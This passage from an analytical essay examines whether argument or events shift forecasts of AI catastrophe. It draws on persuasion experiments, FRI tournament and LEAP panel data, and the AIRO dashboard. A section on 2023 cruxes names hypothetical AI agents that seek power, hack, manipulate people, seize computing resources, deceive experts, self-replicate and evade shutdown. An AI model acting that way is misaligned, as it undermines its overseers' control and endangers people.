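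These follow-up answers are valuable because most studies of persuasion about AI risk stop on the day people hear the arguments. But Gates didn't ask for probabilities before and after, so a "lasting effect" could mean, for example, that someone became more interested in the subject or more convinced that the danger was exaggerated.

Researchers who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect later. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people. This could reflect a real, lasting change of mind, or some people may have been more willing than others to tell a friendly interviewer that the conversation was worthwhile.

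Gates thought newcomers were "maybe" more likely to be affected in the long term, but found it hard to tell. Almost everyone who reported doing something new at work had never heard of AI alignment. Shermohammed and Gates also had the impression that researchers who hadn't thought about human-level AI before were more likely to revise their estimates of when it would arrive. Of the 30 who said at some point that it would never arrive, nine also gave a possible date. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of these conversations, and in each the person gave the date after saying "never", which suggests that they had reconsidered.

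Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured familiarity more systematically. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Experts who knew the idea better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are generally overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than humans, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others.

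Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but a correlation can't establish that. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it and learn its terms. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, who tend to be both worried and familiar with these terms, so they could account for some of the correlation. The correlation is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated.

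In a small experiment within the survey, Field tested more directly whether reading about the danger makes experts worry, randomly assigning each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of fears about alignment. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the choice of reading made no significant difference. One participant said their reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

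Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per reading, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. But if hearing an argument for the first time usually had a large effect, it should have shown up in this group, where so many people barely knew the basic ideas.

### Conspiracy theories and checkable facts

A short conversation can change people's minds considerably on some subjects. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a language model argue against it. Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after. In two experiments with 2,193 people, the researchers changed one feature at a time to see which mattered.

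| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversation with evidence and reasoning | 10.9 |
| 1 | Conversation with a model told to persuade without them | 3.8 |
| 2 | Conversation with evidence and reasoning | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

The last row is a comparison group, and the Harvard study had none like this. It shows that being asked twice accounted for very little of the change. In the first experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, or about 0.59 in log-odds. That is twice the fall in the concerned forecasters' median over eight weeks in 2023, although the session was meant to take less than twenty minutes.

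Participants seem to have changed their minds mostly because of the evidence and reasoning. Warning them that the model would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, also found that it didn't matter whether they described the speaker as an AI or an expert. In their study, belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other claims that most experts reject.

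Forecasts for 2100 are much harder to rebut with evidence than conspiracy theories, which are mostly about past events and can often be checked against records. Someone who thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seems to wave can learn that a rod along the top held it out. If that was their main reason, they now have much less reason to believe the theory. Nobody can look up whether an AI more capable than people will try to take control, and agreeing on the facts about today's systems wouldn't settle the question.

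The conspiracy experiments also tested whether people selected for beliefs that conflicted with the evidence would move in one direction, not whether two sides would converge. In a debate about extinction, each side thinks the other needs correcting, and nobody can yet prove which is right.

Short debates on political and social questions have had less encouraging results. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to defend, except when they debated GPT-4 and it had personal information about them, such as their age and politics.

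If defending a position makes people believe it more, a long adversarial study could strengthen its participants' original views, since they spend weeks explaining them. FRI's participants also had to summarize their opponents' arguments, which may have had the opposite effect.

### AI forecasters reading each other's reasons

Researchers can control a language model's information and discussion partners far more precisely than a person's. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 real events whose outcomes came after the models' training data ended. Each model made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasons, then revised its own.

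Groups of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 became about 4% more accurate, measured by log loss, when all three had the same background information. Log loss penalizes forecasters more the less probability they give to what happens. Groups of three copies of one model didn't improve. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies make the same mistakes, so another copy's reasoning offers no new perspective.

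*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found a similar pattern with smaller models. Groups of three different models discussed 44 outcomes at the 2026 men's football World Cup and agreed on a probability for each. For 31 of the outcomes, the groups' combined forecast was more accurate than the average of the models' independent forecasts. However, Google's model alone was more accurate than the groups. In two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and reviewing research papers, discussion between copies of one model again brought no improvement.

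Neither experiment shows that argument resolves disagreement. Schneider and Schramm measured whether forecasts became more accurate, not whether they moved closer together, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told their models to try to reach a consensus. But we would expect both results if forecasters benefit from each other's reasons only when those reasons include something they wouldn't have thought of alone.

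The source of that benefit is still unclear. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, cites work in which models made more substantial revisions when they had different evidence from one another than when they all had the same evidence. Schneider and Schramm couldn't test this properly, because the background information they supplied didn't make the models' first forecasts any more accurate.

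### Do arguments work mainly the first time?

One explanation for these results is that an argument changes people's forecasts when they first hear it but has little effect after that, because they have already taken it into account. Newcomers at Harvard would then move more than experts, and forecasters who had spent months on the subject would hardly move.

The other studies suggest that this is at best part of the explanation. Most members of the public in AI Impacts' survey had probably never read the argument they were shown, yet about two-thirds gave the same estimate afterwards. The readings in Field's study had no clear effect on experts, many of whom didn't know the basic concepts.

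Costello and colleagues tested the role of earlier exposure more directly. They asked participants how many arguments they had heard against their conspiracy theory and whether they had discussed it with people who disagreed. Those with more exposure changed their beliefs about as much as everyone else. But people who remembered the earlier counterarguments as weaker changed less, by about 3.5 points for each standard deviation in that rating. What people thought of the earlier arguments seems to have mattered more than how many they had heard. This doesn't rule out the first-hearing idea, because the model may have presented facts that were new even to believers who had heard many counterarguments.

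Specialists might also move less because they already have so much other evidence. In Aumann's coin example, someone who has seen no tosses raises their estimate of heads from 50% to 67% after a single head. Someone who has already seen 98 tosses, half of them heads, goes from 50% to only 50.5%, although the latest toss is equally new to both. Similarly, a person who has read about AI for ten years may barely react to a good argument they have never heard.

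Selection could produce the same pattern. Some people become worried when they first hear about AI risk and stop being skeptics. Those who are still skeptical after years of hearing the arguments are disproportionately people the arguments don't persuade, such as FRI's 2023 skeptics, who had stayed below 1% through the tournament.

The Harvard results alone can't separate these explanations, but testing how specialists respond to a truly new argument could help. If specialists don't move because they already know the particular arguments they hear, a new one should affect them about as much as it affects newcomers. If they have accumulated too much evidence for one argument to matter, or are hard to persuade, it should have little effect. Researchers could randomly assign newcomers and specialists to read either a well-known argument or an unpublished one, then ask for their forecasts again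 some months later.

The later forecasts would matter because Kestin and Soares didn't follow up with their audience after that evening. Newcomers who raised their estimates by 20 points may since have heard a good reply and lowered them again. In AI Impacts' first round, where people read the argument and the replies together, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

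## What forecasters did as events arrived (2025–2026)

In 2023, three concerned forecasters lowered their estimates after about two months of news about AI. Far more has happened since, so if events move forecasters more than argument does, the effect should appear in forecasts from 2025 and 2026, especially where researchers asked the same people the same question twice.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

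By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
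| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold there in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems did so in July 2025.

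Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

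The four AI results are still some evidence about which group's views of AI to trust. The experts gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Taken together, the results favor the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but 3 to 1 is more reasonable because the results weren't independent: the same improvement in language models lay behind all four. This evidence also concerns only the speed of AI progress. FRI's finding that short-run accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk doesn't settle which group to trust either, because it pooled AI with subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons.

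The overall scores have another weakness as a guide to 2100. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so people who expected little change did well. The skeptics in 2023 also assumed that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption could improve a forecaster's score on these questions, which didn't test whether it would hold if AI changed the world abruptly.

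More recent forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of progress with what superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and Todd himself had predicted.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
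| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He chose the comparisons himself, so this ranking is weaker evidence than the tournament's scores. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. They were wrong mainly about what AI could do, and less about how quickly it would change everything else.

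### The same question nine months apart

The people most surprised by events should change their forecasts most. FRI has been able to check this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that began with more than 300 experts (including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants write down their reasons but don't debate one another.

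In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts and superforecasters how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the same people's answers from the following spring.

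| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any organized discussion. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, as we would expect if AI progress had surprised them more. But the gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Events may have little effect on people who don't follow them closely or who interpret them differently.

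Regression toward the mean is a poor explanation for the narrowing, because FRI hadn't chosen either group for extreme answers and both averages rose. Deference to experts is harder to rule out, because FRI published its first results in November 2025 and superforecasters could have seen that experts expected more from AI.

The averages also hide a lot of individual variation. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a level and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a level. If large rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The averages probably rose mostly through smaller changes.

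Forecasters can also expect AI to matter more without expecting it to do harm. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. The two groups could come to agree that AI will be as important as electricity and still disagree about whether it might kill everyone.

### Why the new risk forecasts don't show a change of mind

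In LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked directly about AI-related catastrophe, defined as an event in which more than 10% of people die within five years. It also asked for forecasts under two scenarios. In one, AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The figures below for these scenarios are from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the overall figures are from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

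| Median expert's forecast of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Going by these medians, learning that progress was rapid would double an expert's forecast for 2100, a rise of 0.75 in log-odds. The concerned group's median fell by only 0.29 during the eight weeks of debate in 2023. So these experts expect some events to change their forecasts considerably, although people can be wrong about how they will react.

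FRI's published highlights don't include the superforecasters' median for this catastrophe, but they do compare the groups on a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave that a 70% chance, experts 62% and the public 35%. These figures don't show whether superforecasters have moved closer to experts on extinction, because in the tournament the two groups also differed much more over extinction than over lesser disasters. The LEAP panelists' written reasons point to a similar division. Some thought early disasters would lead governments to act before an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

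About 30 AI specialists in the tournament gave a 12% chance to almost the same event, while LEAP's 5% came from a much larger group that includes many economists and policy researchers. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts became less worried during four years in which AI repeatedly beat their expectations. The mix of people can change a median even if nobody changes their mind. If 60 members of a 100-person panel say 15% and 40 say 2%, the median is 15%. If 40 say 15% and 60 say 2%, the median is 2%.

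Comparing forecast dates for advanced AI from 2022 and 2026 can mislead because the wording of the question changed. The experts' median moved from 2046 in 2022 to 2050 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2022 question defined advanced AI by a long list of abilities. For the 2026 question, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), FRI asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Panelists also gave that date on the assumption that it would happen before 2100.

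No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2022 or 2023 extinction questions with the same participants. The repeated question about AI's impact isn't about extinction, and the forecasts of catastrophe are closer to the subject. But the repeated question is better evidence of how events affect forecasters, because FRI has published the catastrophe forecasts for only one date.

### Which of the 2023 cruxes have come true

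Participants in the 2023 study said how various events by 2030 would affect their forecasts. Some of those events now seem to have happened, though FRI does not appear to have formally resolved any of the questions below. The medians are from Rosenberg and colleagues, with skeptics first and the concerned group second.

| Event by 2030 | Chance given in 2023 | Forecast of catastrophe if it happens | Status in December 2026 |
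|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 20% | Appears met |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% / 65% | 0.12% / 25% | Open |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% / 33% | 0.20% / 26% | Looks likely, but the test is in 2030 |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% / 30% | 0.20% / 30% | Open |
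| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | Open |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 6% | Not met |

The clearest case is the crux on mathematics, which covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list and the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Formal resolution requires a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers to agree that the key pieces of the solution came from prompting an AI system.

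Few people had expected it so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date for such a solution was about 2054. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year. The skeptics' 2023 forecast of 20% was therefore fairly good, and twice the concerned group's 10%.

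This event, one of the most surprising achievements in AI since 2023, should hardly change either side's forecast of catastrophe. The two groups' median forecasts for a world in which AI solves such a problem were 0.12% and 20%, the same as their medians at the end of the study.

The coding crux is harder to judge. It follows the rules of a Metaculus question, and "reliably" sets a high standard. In May 2026 METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Most forecasters hadn't expected that until the end of the year. But a model that fails one task in five isn't reliable at that length, so this result can't settle the question, and later models would need to be tested on long programs. Failure would be more informative than success, because it would lower the median concerned participant's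 forecast to 16%, while success would leave it at 25%.

Another crux was a 2023 question about whether AI would win a forecasting contest in 2030 on 100 standardized questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on FRI's benchmark, ForecastBench, but that is a separate test, so the question can't formally resolve before 2030. A win for AI in the 2030 contest would raise the median skeptic's forecast only from 0.10% to 0.20%.

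Misbehavior by AI agents is harder to match to a crux than a mathematical proof is. The fourth question in the table requires a developer to try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million, after the system has done something such as hacking, manipulating people or seizing computing resources. An agent that broke into another company's servers would meet only part of that description if its developer tightened security and kept using it. Another crux required a demonstration that a leading model could deceive human experts over a sustained period. The METR question requires an evaluator to find three abilities together, in realistic conditions. Alarming incidents could become common without clearly resolving any of these questions.

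In a LEAP survey that closed in June 2026, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The question didn't resolve, because it covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

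The crux about alignment researchers seems to be heading toward "no". *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, one of the five researchers named in the crux, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That doesn't suggest his worry has halved, though it isn't a forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100. Nate Soares, another of the five, was still arguing in March 2026 that superhuman AI would probably be fatal. If neither reports a halving by 2030, the other three would all have to for the answer to be "yes". If the answer is "no", the median concerned participant's forecast would rise to about 32%, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.10%, so this crux may widen the gap.

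### Mathematics and shorter timelines

Progress in mathematics helped change Dwarkesh Patel's mind about when powerful AI will arrive. Patel, who hosts a prominent podcast on AI, explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

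He credits both events and argument. Over three months he had debated the question with people on and off his podcast. He had also watched AI advance in "verifiable domains", such as mathematics, where answers can be checked, and had thought about what that implied for AI research. If AI improved just as quickly at research, it could speed up its own development. The mathematical results were new information, but he needed an argument to connect them to superintelligence. A survey with only "events" or "discussion" as possible answers would have missed part of his explanation.

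His change of mind is compatible with the 2023 answers, because someone can expect AI to surpass humans sooner without expecting it to do more harm. The skeptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Getting there 50 years early need not alarm someone who thinks such systems would be safe or would take centuries to displace humans. Others do connect speed with danger. The median risk forecast for 2100 among LEAP's experts is five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. AI's progress in mathematics could therefore raise some people's forecasts of catastrophe by persuading them that AI is advancing faster. The 2023 participants spent at most ten minutes on the mathematics question and may not have thought this through.

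In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discussed a comment from a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel had described. Patel agreed that current models can't automate all white-collar work, and said he had argued for a year and a half that their limited ability to learn holds back their productivity.

Others saw the same mathematical results and still expect advanced AI to take longer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a discussion later that month between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and Kokotajlo expected superintelligence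 in 2027.

They agreed on more than Patel had anticipated. Both thought that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that the world needed a plan either way. Their probabilities were at least 1.4 apart in log-odds, compared with 5.3 for the two groups' final medians in 2023, although the questions were very different. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people and whether it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Progress in mathematics can't settle either question. The debate included no forecasts from before the mathematical breakthroughs, so it doesn't show how far either man had moved. Patel's essay does describe a change, but people have more reason to write about their views when those views have shifted dramatically.

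### Recording updates as they happen

If researchers recorded forecasts continuously, they would not have to rely on anyone's memory. In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a regularly updated dashboard of leading AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks. At launch it used the median of the answers from GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The table compares the first results with the median LEAP expert's answers to a similar question.

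| AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

AIRO's main advantage for studying changes of mind is that researchers can compare forecasts from just before and just after an event. They could also use copies of a model to run an inexpensive version of the four-group experiment that would separate the effects of news from those of discussion, although people might respond differently than the models do.

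The dashboard already includes one test of how events might affect forecasts. Each model forecasts the score that the best AI will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of capability. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

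That figure warrants caution. Alexander writes that when FRI tested AI models about a year earlier, they were significantly worse at conditional forecasts like this one than at ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast doesn't establish causation. Higher scores might go with higher risk because capable systems are dangerous, or because companies that race for high scores also neglect safety. AI forecasters, like human ones, have also underestimated AI progress, which their forecasts of AI risk partly depend on.

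The dashboard's headline number may also change for reasons unrelated to the news. FRI picks the highest-scoring eligible models, one from each model family, so the group will change as companies release new models. At launch, the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If a new model with a forecast of 7.5% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.75%, even if nothing had happened and no model had changed its forecast. AIRO reports each model's forecasts separately, so researchers can avoid this problem by following a single model for as long as it stays on the dashboard.
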